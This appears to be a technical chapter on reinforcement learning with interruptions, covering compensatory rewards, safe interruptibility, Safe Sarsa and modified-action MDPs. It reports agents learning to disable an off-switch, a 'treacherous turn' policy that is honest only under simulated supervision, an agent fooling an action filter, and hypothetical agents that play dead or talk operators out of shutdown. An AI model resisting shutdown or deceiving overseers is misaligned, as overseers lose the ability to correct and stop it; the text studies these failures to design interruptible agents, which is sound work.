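But training code usually stores episodes one after another, so the entry after a cut is the first state of the next episode. Suppose the last reward was 1, the state where the cut happened has a value of 10, and the next episode's starting state has a value of 60. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the correct target is 10.9. Recording the cut as a true ending gives a target of 1, and using the value of the next entry gives 60.4. *rl-triton* (Zehnder, 2026), a library that speeds up these calculations on graphics processors, handles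 this by having the calling program supply the continuation value at each truncation.

An overseer's stop doesn't clearly fit either signal. *Gymnasium* defines termination as an ending that depends on the state reached, and truncation as one that depends on time. An emergency stop comes from outside the task but usually depends on the state, so a programmer who follows these definitions literally would log it as a termination. Pardo and colleagues instead recommend bootstrapping after any early ending that the environment didn't cause.

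Whether a stop is logged as a truncation or a termination can determine what the learner does. Pronovost and colleagues logged their emergency stops as truncations, which changed the target at a stop from $-1$ to $-1 + \gamma V(s')$. They also trained a lunar lander with stops logged as terminations and no penalty for being stopped. Their method should then have reproduced the starting policy, but the lander learned to avoid the stops and its success rate collapsed.

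### Paying the learner for an interruption

Researchers working on how to switch off or reprogram AI systems arrived at the same correction by another route. Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents*, considers an agent that maximises a utility function $u$ until a signal switches it to another function, $v$. Such an agent may have a reason to block the signal or to provoke it. Armstrong removes this reason by adjusting the agent's utility at the switch:

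$$v - \mathbb{E}[v \mid u \to v] + \mathbb{E}[u \mid u \to u].$$

The agent gives up what it expects to gain under $v$ and receives what it would have expected under $u$ if the signal had failed. Armstrong proves that the agent then acts purely on $u$ before the switch and purely on $v$ afterwards, and that it gains nothing by blocking or encouraging the change. Orseau and Armstrong call these adjustments "compensatory rewards".

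Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards*, write the payment in a more general form:

$$C = W(\pi, R) - W(\pi', R').$$

Here $W$ is the agent's estimate of its future reward, $\pi$ and $R$ are its policy and reward function without the change, and $\pi'$ and $R'$ are those with the change.

Now suppose an overseer ends an episode when the learner arrives in $s'$. The learner earns nothing after the stop, so $W(\pi',R') = 0$ and the payment is $C = V_\pi(s')$. Since it arrives one step after the reward $r$, the total for the step is

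$$r + \gamma C = r + \gamma V_\pi(s').$$

This is the bootstrapped target at a truncation. In the warehouse, it amounts to giving the robot 1 point for every wet trip, which brings the estimate for going out back to 1. If the robot could get 0.6 points by sorting boxes after the human carried it indoors, it would be given only 0.4 for the wet trip, and the total would still be 1.

The two methods add the same number in different places. A compensatory reward adds it to the return, so a Monte Carlo learner can use this method too. Bootstrapping adds it only to the learner's target and doesn't change the rewards.

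The compensatory reward also works when the episode continues under the overseer's control. Sarsa's target then contains $\gamma Q(s',a')$, where $a'$ is the overseer's action. If the learner would have chosen $a$, the compensatory reward is $\gamma[Q(s',a) - Q(s',a')]$, which cancels the overseer's term and leaves a target of $r + \gamma Q(s',a)$. The post *Indifference and compensatory rewards* notes that the compensatory reward is zero for off-policy learners, because their value estimates don't depend on the policy they are made to follow.

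Armstrong points out that a fully compensated agent, which has no reason to resist its off-switch, has no reason to protect it either, and might take it apart for materials. A learner that bootstraps past every stop likewise has no reason to resist or protect its off-switch.

Armstrong and O'Rourke also assume that the agent knows how its world works, so it can calculate $W$ correctly. A reinforcement learner has to estimate this value from experience, and the cuts limit what it experiences.

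### When every visit ends in a cut

Suppose the overseer ends the episode on a fraction $h$ of arrivals in $s'$. The learner can then estimate $V(s')$ only from the remaining $1-h$, where the episode continues. At $h = 0.99$, a thousand arrivals leave ten useful ones. The estimate is noisier, but with more data it still approaches the right value if the episodes that continue are typical of all arrivals. They aren't if the overseer stops episodes that are going badly for reasons the state doesn't record.

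At $h = 1$, no data bear on $V(s')$. A tabular learner keeps the initial value the programmer chose. If that value is 0, bootstrapping gives the same target as recording the transition as terminal, while a value of 100 attracts the learner to the state. A neural network extrapolates $V(s')$ from states that look similar.

Normally, a learner that overestimates a state's value goes there, finds less reward than it predicted and lowers its estimate. If the episode is always cut off there, the learner never observes the rewards that would correct the estimate. The overestimate can persist, and it spreads to the states that lead there.

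Time limits usually cause only a mild form of this problem. A hopper's posture at step 300 is much like its posture at step 50, so the learner has seen many episodes continue from similar states. The problem is worse when every episode starts in the same place and the goal is 80 steps away but the limit is 50. The learner then never sees the goal, and its estimates at the limit are guesses. Pardo and colleagues recommend varying the starting states enough for the learner to explore properly. A state that one episode reaches only at the limit can then occur early in another.

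Another option is to let the episode run past its nominal limit and use the extra rewards in place of a guess. *Actor-Critic Pretraining for Proximal Policy Optimization* (2026) does this until the missing remainder is negligible. If no reward exceeds $r_{\max}$, stopping at $T^{\text{ext}}$ instead of $T$ leaves an error of at most

$$\frac{r_{\max}\,\gamma^{\,T^{\text{ext}}-T}}{1-\gamma}.$$

With $r_{\max} = 1$ and $\gamma = 0.99$, reducing the error below 1 point takes about 460 extra steps. This method doesn't need an estimate of $v(s')$, but it works only if the episode can safely continue.

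A learner often can't find out what would have happened after an emergency stop, because the stop depends on where the learner is rather than on elapsed time. If entering the dangerous area always triggers the stop, starting from a different state doesn't help. Orseau and Armstrong recognised a related problem, which is that the learner may never converge to the best policy if the overseer is certain to interrupt in some situations. Their theory therefore keeps the probability of interruption below 1 during learning and lets it approach 1 only in the limit.

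An experiment by Pronovost and colleagues gives an idea of how much hidden data a learner can tolerate. They stopped a lunar lander at random, even when it was doing nothing wrong, and logged these false stops as truncations. With no false stops, the lander succeeded 99% of the time. When 80% of otherwise successful episodes would have contained a false stop, it still succeeded 92% of the time. At 98% the success rate fell to 78%, and at 99% to 61%. They attribute the decline to the later states that the stops hid, though the penalty of 1 for each false stop may explain part of it. When they instead made the overseer miss 99% of the steps where it should have stopped the lander, the lander still succeeded 95% of the time.

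An overseer who can safely let a few episodes through can therefore give the learner the evidence it needs. At the edge of a cliff, letting even one through may be too dangerous. The trainer then has to get the value another way, for instance by estimating it in a simulator or setting it to a fixed negative number. A fixed number plays the same role as the final reward that Sun and colleagues add when a learner exceeds its safety budget, and the trainer has to choose it just as carefully.

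## Interruptions that replace the agent's action

When a learner nears the edge of a cliff, an overseer can take over the controls, steer it to safety and hand control back instead of ending the episode. Because the episode continues, the trainer doesn't have to guess what the rest would have been worth. Orseau and Armstrong built their theory of interruption on this idea, treating an interruption as a policy that temporarily replaces the learner's own. In the data, the learner therefore appears to have stepped back by choice.

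### Who picks the action

An interruption scheme has three parts. The interruption function $I(s)$, between 0 and 1, sets how strongly state $s$ calls for an interruption. It could be 1 when a sensor detects the cliff edge or an operator sends a stop signal, and 0 otherwise. The interruption policy $\pi^{\text{INT}}$ picks the actions during an interruption, such as stepping back or stopping all motion. The bound $\theta_t$, also between 0 and 1, is the probability that the agent gives way at step $t$ when $I(s)=1$. (It is unrelated to the policy parameters $\theta$ in the policy-gradient formula.) If $\pi$ is the learner's own policy, the agent actually follows the mixture

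$$\text{INT}^{\theta}(\pi)(a \mid s) = \theta_t I(s)\,\pi^{\text{INT}}(a \mid s) + \big(1-\theta_t I(s)\big)\,\pi(a \mid s).$$

The human may press the button whenever they like, and $\theta_t$ is the chance that a press takes effect. $\theta_t$ is part of the agent, so the designers choose it. With $I(s)=1$ and $\theta_t=0.9$, a robot whose own policy is to walk on will follow the overseer's policy 90% of the time and walk on the other 10%.

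An override doesn't change how the world responds to actions. A step back from the edge leads to the same place and earns the same reward whether the robot or the overseer chose it. Each recorded step is therefore accurate evidence about the action the agent carried out. This isn't true of a forced ending, which changes what follows the action. That limits what the theory can predict about experiments such as Möhn's *Questions on the (Non-)Interruptibility of Sarsa(λ) and Q-learning*, where each interruption ended the episode. Both algorithms' behaviour shifted somewhat, and Möhn drew no firm conclusion.

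### Acting as if no interruption will follow

Overriding an agent's actions can bias what it learns when the agent is still learning. If a designer trains the agent without interruptions and then freezes its policy, an override added afterwards has no effect on learning.

Orseau and Armstrong call a learner safely interruptible if it ends up acting optimally on the assumption that nobody will interrupt it again, however often people have done so before. Let $h_t$ be the history up to step $t$, generated under the mixed policy, and let $\pi^*$ be the best policy for the task without interruptions. The learner's policy $\pi$ is safely interruptible if, for every $I$ and every $\pi^{\text{INT}}$, there is a sequence $\theta_t$ that tends to 1 and for which

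$$\lim_{t\to\infty}\big[V_{\pi^*}(h_t) - V_{\pi}(h_t)\big] = 0$$

with probability 1. Both values assume that interruptions stop at step $t$. A weaker version requires only that the average of this gap over time tends to zero.

The two policies start from the same history, so the definition doesn't count damage that has already happened. A robot that has broken one of its two arms can satisfy the definition by doing as well as a one-armed robot can.

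*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) uses "interruptibility" more broadly, to mean that operators can safely pause, redirect, stop and reverse an agent's actions, and that the agent can't tamper with the controls. The 2016 definition assumes that the override works and concerns only its effect on learning. Safe interruptibility is about making agents indifferent to changes in their policies. MIRI, a research institute with which Armstrong was affiliated, contrasted it with earlier work on utility indifference, which aimed to make agents indifferent to changes in their goals.

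A two-state example shows how a learner can fail to meet the definition. In state $s_1$, action $b$ earns 0.9 and keeps the learner there, while action $a$ earns 1 and leads to $s_2$. In $s_2$, action $a$ again earns 1, but an interruption forces action $b$, which earns 0. The discount factor is 0.5.

Without interruptions, the best policy is always to take $a$, for a value of $1/(1-0.5) = 2$. Now let the overseer interrupt in $s_2$ with probability $\theta$. From $s_1$, always choosing $a$ is worth less than

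$$1 + 0.5\,(1-\theta) + \frac{0.5^2}{1-0.5},$$

which is 1.75 at $\theta = 0.5$. The true value is lower still, because this sum includes only the first possible interruption. Staying in $s_1$ and always taking $b$ is worth $0.9/(1-0.5) = 1.8$. A learner that counts the interruptions therefore settles for $b$. It never enters $s_2$ again, so nobody interrupts it again, and its policy stays 0.2 below the optimum for the original task. The gap in the definition never closes. A safely interruptible learner instead keeps going to $s_2$, even though the overseer keeps stopping it there and it earns less than it could.

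### The term that carries the interruption

Q-learning and Sarsa both move $Q(s_t,a_t)$ a small step $\alpha$ towards a target:

$$\text{Q-learning:}\quad Q(s_t,a_t) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,Q(s_t,a_t) + \alpha\big[r_t + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s_{t+1},a')\big]$$

$$\text{Sarsa:}\quad Q(s_t,a_t) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,Q(s_t,a_t) + \alpha\big[r_t + \gamma\, Q(s_{t+1},a_{t+1})\big]$$

The updates differ only in the last term, where Sarsa's $a_{t+1}$ may be the overseer's action. Once random exploration has faded, Sarsa's average target is

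$$r + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s'}\Big[\theta I(s')\,\mathbb{E}_{a'\sim\pi^{\text{INT}}}\big[Q(s',a')\big] + \big(1-\theta I(s')\big)\max_{a'} Q(s',a')\Big].$$

The first term in the brackets brings the interruption into the estimate.

In the two-state example, Q-learning estimates that $a$ in $s_1$ is worth $1 + 0.5 \times 2 = 2$ and that taking $b$ once is worth $0.9 + 0.5 \times 2 = 1.9$, so it goes to $s_2$. The interruptions teach it only that $b$ is a poor action in $s_2$, which is true. Its target for $a$ in $s_1$ uses the maximum value in $s_2$, which is the value of $a$, so the low value of $b$ doesn't affect its estimates in $s_1$. Sarsa's target for $a$ in $s_1$ includes the low value of $b$ whenever the overseer steps in, so Sarsa learns to stay in $s_1$ when $\theta$ is 0.5 or more.

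Orseau and Armstrong correct this with a variant called Safe Sarsa. Its target is $r_t + \gamma\,Q(s_{t+1},a')$, where $a'$ is a fresh sample from the learner's own policy. When the overseer steps in, the agent still carries out the overseer's action, but the update uses $a'$. This gives the same target as Sarsa with a compensatory reward, without giving the agent any extra reward.

The proof relies on a property called contraction. If the entries of two Q-tables differ by at most $d$, then after the average update is applied to both, they differ by at most $\gamma d$, plus an error that disappears as exploration fades. This is because the rewards are the same and cancel, and the next state's values are discounted by $\gamma$. Repeated updates therefore bring every starting table to the same final table.

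Ordinary Sarsa's update is also a contraction, so it converges reliably. But its average contains $\theta$, $I$ and $\pi^{\text{INT}}$, so it converges to the values of the interrupted policy. Safe Sarsa's average contains none of these terms, so it converges to the values Sarsa would reach without interruptions. As exploration fades, these values become optimal.

*Q-OIL* (2026), a robot-learning method, confines the effect of interventions in a similar way. It gives the learner a bonus on the steps where a human corrects it, to encourage it to explore what the human did. If a single value estimate included the bonus and bootstrapped from itself, the bonus would spread to earlier steps and reward the actions that made the human step in. The method therefore keeps two estimates. One is trained on the task reward alone. The other adds the bonus at the current step but bootstraps from the task-only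 estimate, so the bonus doesn't reach earlier steps.

Replacing one action is enough only if the target looks one step ahead. Sarsa(λ) combines targets over many steps, so it also includes rewards the agent earned while the overseer was acting. Monte Carlo learners, which use the whole return, have the same problem. In *Virtuously Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Åslund, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2018) left a safe version of Sarsa(λ) as an open problem.

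Orseau and Armstrong also left open whether policy-search methods, which adjust the policy directly, are as easy to make safely interruptible. Such methods may have no next-action term to replace. Langlois and Everitt later showed that methods which compare whole policies by their total reward take overrides into account.

### Why some interruptions must fail

These proofs require the agent to try every action in every state infinitely often. If $\theta I(s) = 1$, the overseer picks every action in $s$, so the agent never tries the actions the overseer avoids.

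In the two-state example, an overseer who always interrupts in $s_2$ prevents the agent from ever taking $a$ there. If $Q(s_2,a)$ started at 0, it stays at 0. The agent then values going to $s_2$ at 1.45 at most, and staying in $s_1$ at 1.8. Even Q-learning learns to avoid the overseer here, because it has no data to correct its initial estimate.

The probability $\theta_t$ must therefore stay below 1 during learning and approach 1 slowly. Suppose the learner picks a random action with probability $\varepsilon$ and otherwise takes the action with the largest Q-value. Let $n(s)$ be the number of visits to state $s$ so far, and $m$ the number of actions. Orseau and Armstrong propose

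$$\varepsilon(s) = \frac{c}{\sqrt{n(s)}}, \qquad \theta(s) = 1 - \frac{c'}{\sqrt{n(s)}},$$

with $c$ and $c'$ above 0 and at most 1. In the worst case, the overseer wants to interrupt on every visit and never chooses some action $a$. The agent then tries $a$ only if the interruption fails and the learner happens to explore it, which has a probability of at least

$$\frac{\varepsilon(s)}{m}\,\big(1-\theta(s)\big) = \frac{c\,c'}{m\,n(s)}.$$

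The sum $1 + \tfrac12 + \tfrac13 + \dots$ grows without limit, so the agent will try $a$ infinitely often. If $\theta$ were $1 - c'/n(s)$ with the same $\varepsilon$, the probabilities would shrink as $1/n^{3/2}$ and their sum would be finite, so the agent might never try $a$ again after the first few times.

The sum grows very slowly, though. With two actions and $c = c' = 1$, the bound guarantees an average of about 5 tries of $a$ in the first 10,000 visits and about 7 in the first million. The agent ignores 1% of calls to interrupt on the 10,000th visit and 0.1% on the millionth. Another schedule, $\theta_t = 1 - c'/\log t$, depends only on time. With $c' = 1$, the agent would still ignore almost 5% of calls after a billion steps.

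A smaller $c'$ makes failures rarer from the start. At $c' = 0.01$, 1% of calls fail on the first visit, but the guaranteed exploration is also 100 times slower. El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues (2017), in *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, note that the slow schedule is designed for an operator who tries to interrupt at every step, and that a faster one may be enough in practice. If the overseer sometimes lets the agent act freely in a state, those visits provide the exploration. At a cliff edge, the overseer would want to interrupt every time, so the worst case is realistic, and each failed interruption may be harmful.

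Orseau and Armstrong asked whether $\theta$ could approach 1 faster without losing convergence. Åslund and colleagues proved that it can follow $1 - c'/n(s)$ if the learner always explores enough to give every action at least some minimum probability $p$. The chance of trying an action is then at least $p\,c'/n(s)$, and the sum of these chances again grows without limit. However, this learner never becomes fully optimal, because it never stops exploring.

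### Before convergence, and with several learners

Even with a suitable schedule, the guarantee holds only in the limit of infinite training. Besides the usual conditions for tabular Q-learning, it assumes that the agent can get from any state to any other. This assumption fails if, for example, falling off a cliff would destroy the robot.

El Mhamdi and colleagues proposed a definition that doesn't depend on reaching an optimal policy. It keeps the exploration condition and also requires that, for given Q-values and a given state and action, the distribution of the next update not depend on $\theta$. Q-learning and Safe Sarsa satisfy this at every step, but ordinary Sarsa doesn't. Interruptions can still push the agent towards some states, so the learner updates some entries of the table more often than others. After limited training, two Q-learners can therefore have different estimates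 because one was interrupted more, even though each update was correct.

Groups of learners need the new definition because they may never settle on an optimal policy. In the paper's example, two self-driving cars earn reward for reaching their destination quickly and lose some for driving too close to the car in front. Adam, in the first car, often takes over and brakes, but not when Bob's car is close behind, because he fears a collision. Adam's braking slows both cars, so Bob's car learns to prevent it by following too closely. When snow makes the road dangerous, Adam can no longer brake safely.

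Nobody overrides Bob's car, so Safe Sarsa would have no action to replace in its updates. Adam's interruptions still affect what the car learns, because they change the traffic around it. An algorithm that is safely interruptible when one car learns alone can therefore lose that property when another learner shares the road.

### Unreliable perception and memory

The theory also assumes that the agent always knows which state it is in. Åslund and colleagues studied what happens when a fault or an attacker distorts its observations. In their example, the best action in state $y$ is $a$, which leads to state $z$. In $z$ the agent should take $b$, because $a$ loses 30 points and leaves it in $z$. The operator can interrupt only in $y$. If $z$ starts to look like $y$, an agent that always takes the action it considers best will repeat $a$ in $z$ forever, and the operator can't stop it.

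An agent that kept a 5% chance of taking $b$ would escape after 20 steps on average, but it would also deviate from its best action on 5% of ordinary steps. The designer has to trade the probability of acting optimally in the long run against that of escaping such a trap. Orseau and Armstrong let exploration fade to zero, which secures the optimal policy but leaves no way out of $z$.

Permanent random exploration is dangerous near a real cliff. Åslund and colleagues therefore suggest ranking the actions by Q-value and letting the probability of choosing the lowest-ranked ones fall to zero. This works only if the designer knows how many actions are unsafe and the Q-values rank those actions last.

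An override can also do harm after learning has stopped, by affecting the agent's memory. Conrad and colleagues isolated this effect in simulated drones by copying the memory of a drone that had just been interrupted into an otherwise identical drone that had flown undisturbed. The second drone's position and current observations stayed the same, but its collision rate rose by 4.6%. Safe interruptibility concerns what an agent learns, so it doesn't cover this harm.

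During training, the policy's update excluded the overridden steps because the policy's proposed action hadn't caused the reward. The value function still learned from the whole flight, including the manoeuvres the supervisor chose. Its estimates for earlier steps therefore include the effects of interruptions, which suits a drone that is likely to be overridden.

### More general agents

Orseau and Armstrong extended their result to an idealised agent that can face any deterministic environment a computer program could produce. The agent goes through a list of possible environments, acts optimally for the first one that fits everything it has seen, and sometimes explores at random for many steps in a row. Some of these explorations must run without interruption, because ruling out a wrong environment may take a long sequence of actions. With $\theta_t = 1 - 1/\log(t+1)$, uninterrupted explorations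 happen often enough for the agent to satisfy the weaker, averaged definition. No computer could run this agent, so the theorem shows only that an agent can be this general and still be safely interruptible in principle.

An agent that plans as if it will never be stopped can plan badly, which is why Orseau and Armstrong made an exception for scheduled shutdowns. If a shutdown is due at 2 a.m., a robot that ignores it may start a two-hour delivery at 1:30. Q-learning's target has no term for the shutdown, so further training won't correct the robot's mistake.

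*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) describes a further problem for agents that can reason about their operators. Suppose an agent plans as if its off-switch did nothing, but learns that its operator expects the switch to work and would scrap an agent that carried on. The agent may then plan to "play dead" whenever the operator presses the switch. Because playing dead earns less reward, the operator's expected reaction, rather than the override itself, gives the agent a reason to talk the operator out of pressing the switch or to gain enough power to prevent it.

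Ebtekar and Cohen's own agent also plans as if it will never hand over control, but it automatically hands control to a trusted mentor policy when its estimate of future reward falls below a threshold. They expect this to be more robust, because the mentor can redirect the agent or shut it down after an unexpected failure. But the agent might build a successor without this mechanism, and the mentor might be unable to stop that successor.

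## Which learning algorithms adapt to being overridden

In 2017, Leike and colleagues predicted that off-policy methods such as Q-learning would ignore overrides, while on-policy methods such as Sarsa and policy gradients, which learn about the behaviour that produced the data, would adapt to them.

Leike and colleagues' experiments fitted the rule. In the off-switch grid, the on-policy method A2C learned to press the button that disables interruptions, while Rainbow, an elaborate form of Q-learning with a neural network, did not. In another grid, a bottle of whisky stood between the agent and some gold. The whisky was worth 5 points and the gold 50, but an agent that drank the whisky would make 90% of its later moves at random. Rainbow drank the whisky, but walked around the bottle when the researchers gave it Sarsa's update instead.

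Rainbow ignored interruptions only after a code change made it update on the action it carried out instead of the one it had proposed. It also quickly learned to avoid the whisky when its targets included three steps of rewards instead of one.

Langlois and Everitt showed in 2021 that the rule does not always hold. Safe Sarsa, for example, is on-policy but learns the same policy as Q-learning. They argue that the deciding factor is an algorithm's objective in the limit, the equation its estimates solve after enough training.

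### The modified-action MDP

Theorists usually model a task as a Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of the states $S$, the actions $A$, the transition probabilities $P_S(s' \mid s,a)$, the rewards $R(s,a)$ and the discount $\gamma$. This model assumes that the agent carries out whatever action its policy picks. Langlois and Everitt drop the assumption by adding a function $P_A(a \mid \pi, s)$, the probability that the agent carries out $a$ in state $s$ when its policy is $\pi$. The result is a modified-action MDP:

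$$\widetilde{M} = (S, A, P_S, P_A, R, \gamma).$$

If $P_A(a \mid \pi, s) = \pi(a \mid s)$, the model is an ordinary MDP. Orseau and Armstrong's interruption scheme is another special case. The new model covers more because $P_A$ can depend on the whole policy. An overseer could simulate what the policy would do in some other situation, or look inside the neural network, before letting it act. Overrides can also be accidental. A broken motor can make the executed action differ from the intended one, and so can compressing a network to fit cheaper hardware.

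*Discovering Agents* (2022) redraws this model's causal diagram and makes explicit that a policy can adapt to the override rule but can't react to a particular override, because the agent decides before the override happens.

A learner can adapt to being overridden in two ways. It can change which states it visits, for example by hiding from the overseer or disabling an off-switch, which Langlois and Everitt call an adversarial state incentive. It can also change its immediate choice, by picking an action or shaping the policy itself so that the overseer doesn't step in, which they call an adversarial policy incentive. The second incentive can be harmless, as when a robot picks a permitted action, but they also cite an experiment by Saunders and colleagues in which an agent learned to fool the trained filter that checked its actions.

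### Four objectives

**Reward maximisation** means finding the policy with the highest average return, with overrides included in the average:

$$\pi = \arg\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t R_t \,\Big|\, \pi\Big].$$

Evolution strategies directly maximise the reward actually received. They try many slightly different policies and move towards those that score best, without using any knowledge of states or transitions. They favour any change that raises the actual score, so they adapt to being overridden by changing both the states they visit and their immediate choices. They need far more data than other methods, which is why direct reward maximisation is relatively rare.

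With each of the other three objectives, the learner estimates Q-values and picks the action with the largest one. They differ only in the next action, $a'$, that the target uses:

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{Bellman optimality:}\quad & Q(s,a) = R(s,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s'}\big[\max_{a'} Q(s',a')\big]\\
\text{Virtual policy value:}\quad & Q(s,a) = R(s,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s'}\,\mathbb{E}_{a'\sim\pi(\cdot\mid s')}\big[Q(s',a')\big]\\
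\text{Empirical policy value:}\quad & Q(s,a) = R(s,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s'}\,\mathbb{E}_{a'\sim P_A(\cdot\mid\pi,s')}\big[Q(s',a')\big]
\end{aligned}$$

**Bellman optimality** is the objective of Q-learning. $P_A$ doesn't appear in its equation, so the learner doesn't adapt to overrides and the solution is the best policy for the task without them.

**Virtual policy value** uses an action drawn from the learner's own policy. This is Safe Sarsa's update, which Langlois and Everitt call Virtual Sarsa. Again, $P_A$ is absent and the learner doesn't adapt.

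**Empirical policy value** uses the action the agent actually carried out next, as ordinary Sarsa does. Future overrides therefore lower or raise the estimate, and the learner adapts by changing which states it visits. It doesn't adapt its immediate choice to a possible override, because $Q(s,a)$ is the value of $a$ assuming the agent carries it out.

In an ordinary MDP, all four objectives lead to the same best policies. With overrides, the empirical objective may have no solution, because there may be no policy that is best according to its own Q-values. In Langlois and Everitt's example, the discount is 0.9, action 1 is worth 2 points, action 2 is worth $-2$, and action 3 earns 1 point and leaves the agent where it was. The overseer replaces action 3 with action 2, but only if the policy picks action 3 with certainty. As long as the policy sometimes picks action 1 instead, action 3 is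 worth at least $1 + 0.9 \times 2 = 2.8$, so the learner should always pick it. Once it does, the overseer will override the next action, and action 3 is worth only $1 - 0.9 \times 2 = -0.8$, which is less than the 2 points from action 1.

When a solution exists, ordinary Sarsa converges to it under the usual exploration condition.

### A supervisor that simulates the policy

Langlois and Everitt built a small task, Simulation-Oversight, in which the four objectives lead to three different policies. The agent chooses to do a job in simulation or for real, but 10% of the time it ends up in the other setting. It can complete the job honestly or exploit a flaw in the reward function. Honest work earns 0 points in simulation and 2 for real, while exploiting the flaw earns 1 and 3, respectively. Before the agent acts for real, a supervisor simulates its policy. If the policy exploits the flaw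 in simulation, the supervisor forces the agent to abort, which earns it $-3$ points.

They trained each algorithm 100 times, and every run of an algorithm ended with the same policy:

- Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa chose the real job and tried to exploit it. They also exploited the simulation, so the supervisor stopped them every time they reached the real job. Their average reward works out at $0.9 \times (-3) + 0.1 \times 1 = -2.6$.
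- Empirical Sarsa chose the simulation and exploited it, for an average of 0.6. It had learned that the real job ended badly. But it didn't learn to behave honestly in simulation, because its Q-values there contain nothing about the effect on the supervisor.
- The evolution strategy chose the real job, worked honestly in simulation and exploited the flaw for real. This averages 2.7, against 1.8 for a policy that chooses the real job and is honest everywhere.

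Langlois and Everitt compare the evolution strategy's policy to a "treacherous turn", in which an agent behaves well under test so that people trust it with higher stakes. They consider Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa arguably preferable, even though these earn the least reward, because their failures make the flaw in the reward function obvious. Both started with the honest policy because of how the code broke ties, then abandoned it for one that earned much less.

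### The off-switch and the whisky

Langlois and Everitt also trained the four algorithms on slightly modified versions of Leike and colleagues' two grids, with 15 runs each. In the whisky grid, they changed the random moves the agent makes after drinking the whisky so that they mostly lead away from the goal.

| Algorithm | Objective | Adapts through | Simulation-Oversight, average reward | Disables the off-switch | Drinks the whisky |
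|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | Bellman optimality | nothing | −2.6 | No | Yes |
| Virtual Sarsa | Virtual policy value | nothing | −2.6 | No | Yes |
| Empirical Sarsa | Empirical policy value | states | 0.6 | Yes | No |
| Evolution strategy | Reward maximisation | states and immediate choice | 2.7 | Yes | No |

No algorithm got both grids right. Those that left the off-switch alone drank the whisky, and those that avoided the whisky disabled the off-switch. (Virtual Sarsa became more likely to disable the switch near the end of training. Langlois and Everitt attribute this to instability from a fixed learning rate.)

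The designers want the agent not to try to prevent interruptions, which are the overseer's decisions, and to avoid drunkenness, which is damage. But in both grids something replaces the agent's actions for a while, and Q-learning treats every such replacement the same way. It estimates what a drunk agent could earn by walking straight to the gold, so the whisky appears to add 5 points with no downside. Any learner that completely ignores overrides will also ignore this kind of damage.

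### Logging the intended action

The designer can change the outcome by changing which action the software records. In Langlois and Everitt's grid, a drunk agent takes its intended action 10% of the time and otherwise makes a random move, which is to the right 10% of the time. If the agent decides to move right, it does so with probability $0.1 + 0.9 \times 0.1 = 0.19$. It moves left or down with probability 0.36 each, and up with probability 0.09.

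If the log contains the executed action, a stumble to the left counts as evidence about moving left. The estimate for moving right stays high, because a step that really goes right does bring the agent closer to the gold. If the log contains the intended action, the same stumble counts as evidence about deciding to move right. The override has then become part of how the world responds to decisions:

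$$P'(s' \mid s, a) = \sum_{\tilde a} P(\tilde a \mid s, a)\, P_S(s' \mid s, \tilde a),$$

where $a$ is the intended action and $\tilde a$ the executed one. In this world, being drunk is a state in which no decision works well, and Langlois and Everitt expect Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa to avoid the whisky.

The same change in the off-switch grid would make Q-learning press the button, because deciding to walk on from the interruption tile would often leave the agent where it was. This is why Rainbow's code needed changing. For Q-learning to behave correctly in both grids, the designer has to log the executed action for interruptions and the intended action for damage. Someone therefore has to decide in advance whether each override counts as an interruption or as damage, and the software has to be able to tell them apart.

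This works only if the override depends solely on the policy's choice in the current state. The supervisor in Simulation-Oversight doesn't meet this condition, because it intervenes during the real job based on what the policy would do in simulation.

### Policy-gradient methods

Langlois and Everitt's main analysis doesn't cover policy gradients, but they did test REINFORCE, the simplest policy-gradient method. The agent chose among three actions worth 1, 0 and $-1$, with an override designed to favour whichever actions the policy made unlikely. Q-learning and both versions of Sarsa always picked the best action and averaged $-0.46$. The evolution strategy put most of its probability on the worst action and averaged 0.55. REINFORCE divided its probability almost equally between the best and middle actions and had the lowest average, $-0.54$. Langlois and Everitt left an explanation of this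 result to future work.

For simpler overrides, we can predict the effect on learning from the policy-gradient formula, which multiplies $\nabla \log \pi(a \mid s)$ by the return minus the baseline. The trainer can use either the intended or the executed action as $a$.

The formula with the **intended action** is correct for the world with overrides, provided the overrides depend only on the state and that action. The learner then maximises the reward it actually gets. It adapts both through the states it visits and through its immediate choices, as A2C did when it learned to press the button. It would probably not discover the treacherous policy in Simulation-Oversight, though, because honest work earns less in simulation and the gradient doesn't credit that work for the supervisor's later leniency.

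If the update uses the **executed action**, the data no longer come from the policy in the formula. Suppose an overseer always makes a robot step back from a cliff edge, and the return afterwards is 5. If the baseline is 3, the update makes stepping back more likely, so the robot learns to imitate the overseer. If the baseline is 8, the update makes walking on more likely, although the data contain nothing about what happens when the robot walks on. The returns of earlier steps still include the effects of the override, so the learner also adapts by changing which states it visits, much like Empirical Sarsa.

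Conrad and colleagues left the overridden steps out of the policy update for their drones. This avoids the errors at those steps, but the states the learner visits still lead it to adapt to being overridden.

PPO adds a further complication. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines its central quantity as the ratio

$$\frac{\pi_\theta(a \mid s)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a \mid s)},$$

where $\pi_{\text{old}}$ is the policy that generated the data. PPO clips this ratio, usually at 20% above or below 1, to prevent large changes. If a human chose the action, $\pi_{\text{old}}$ didn't generate it and may have given it a probability of only 1%. The clipping then removes any incentive to raise it beyond 1.2% in one round of updates. If the human made the same correction in ten rounds, the probability would reach only about 6%. GRPO uses a similar clipped ratio for each token of a response. If a filter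 swaps a token while a language model is writing, scoring the model's own token gives it credit or blame for the filter's choice, and scoring the replacement trains the model on a token it didn't pick.

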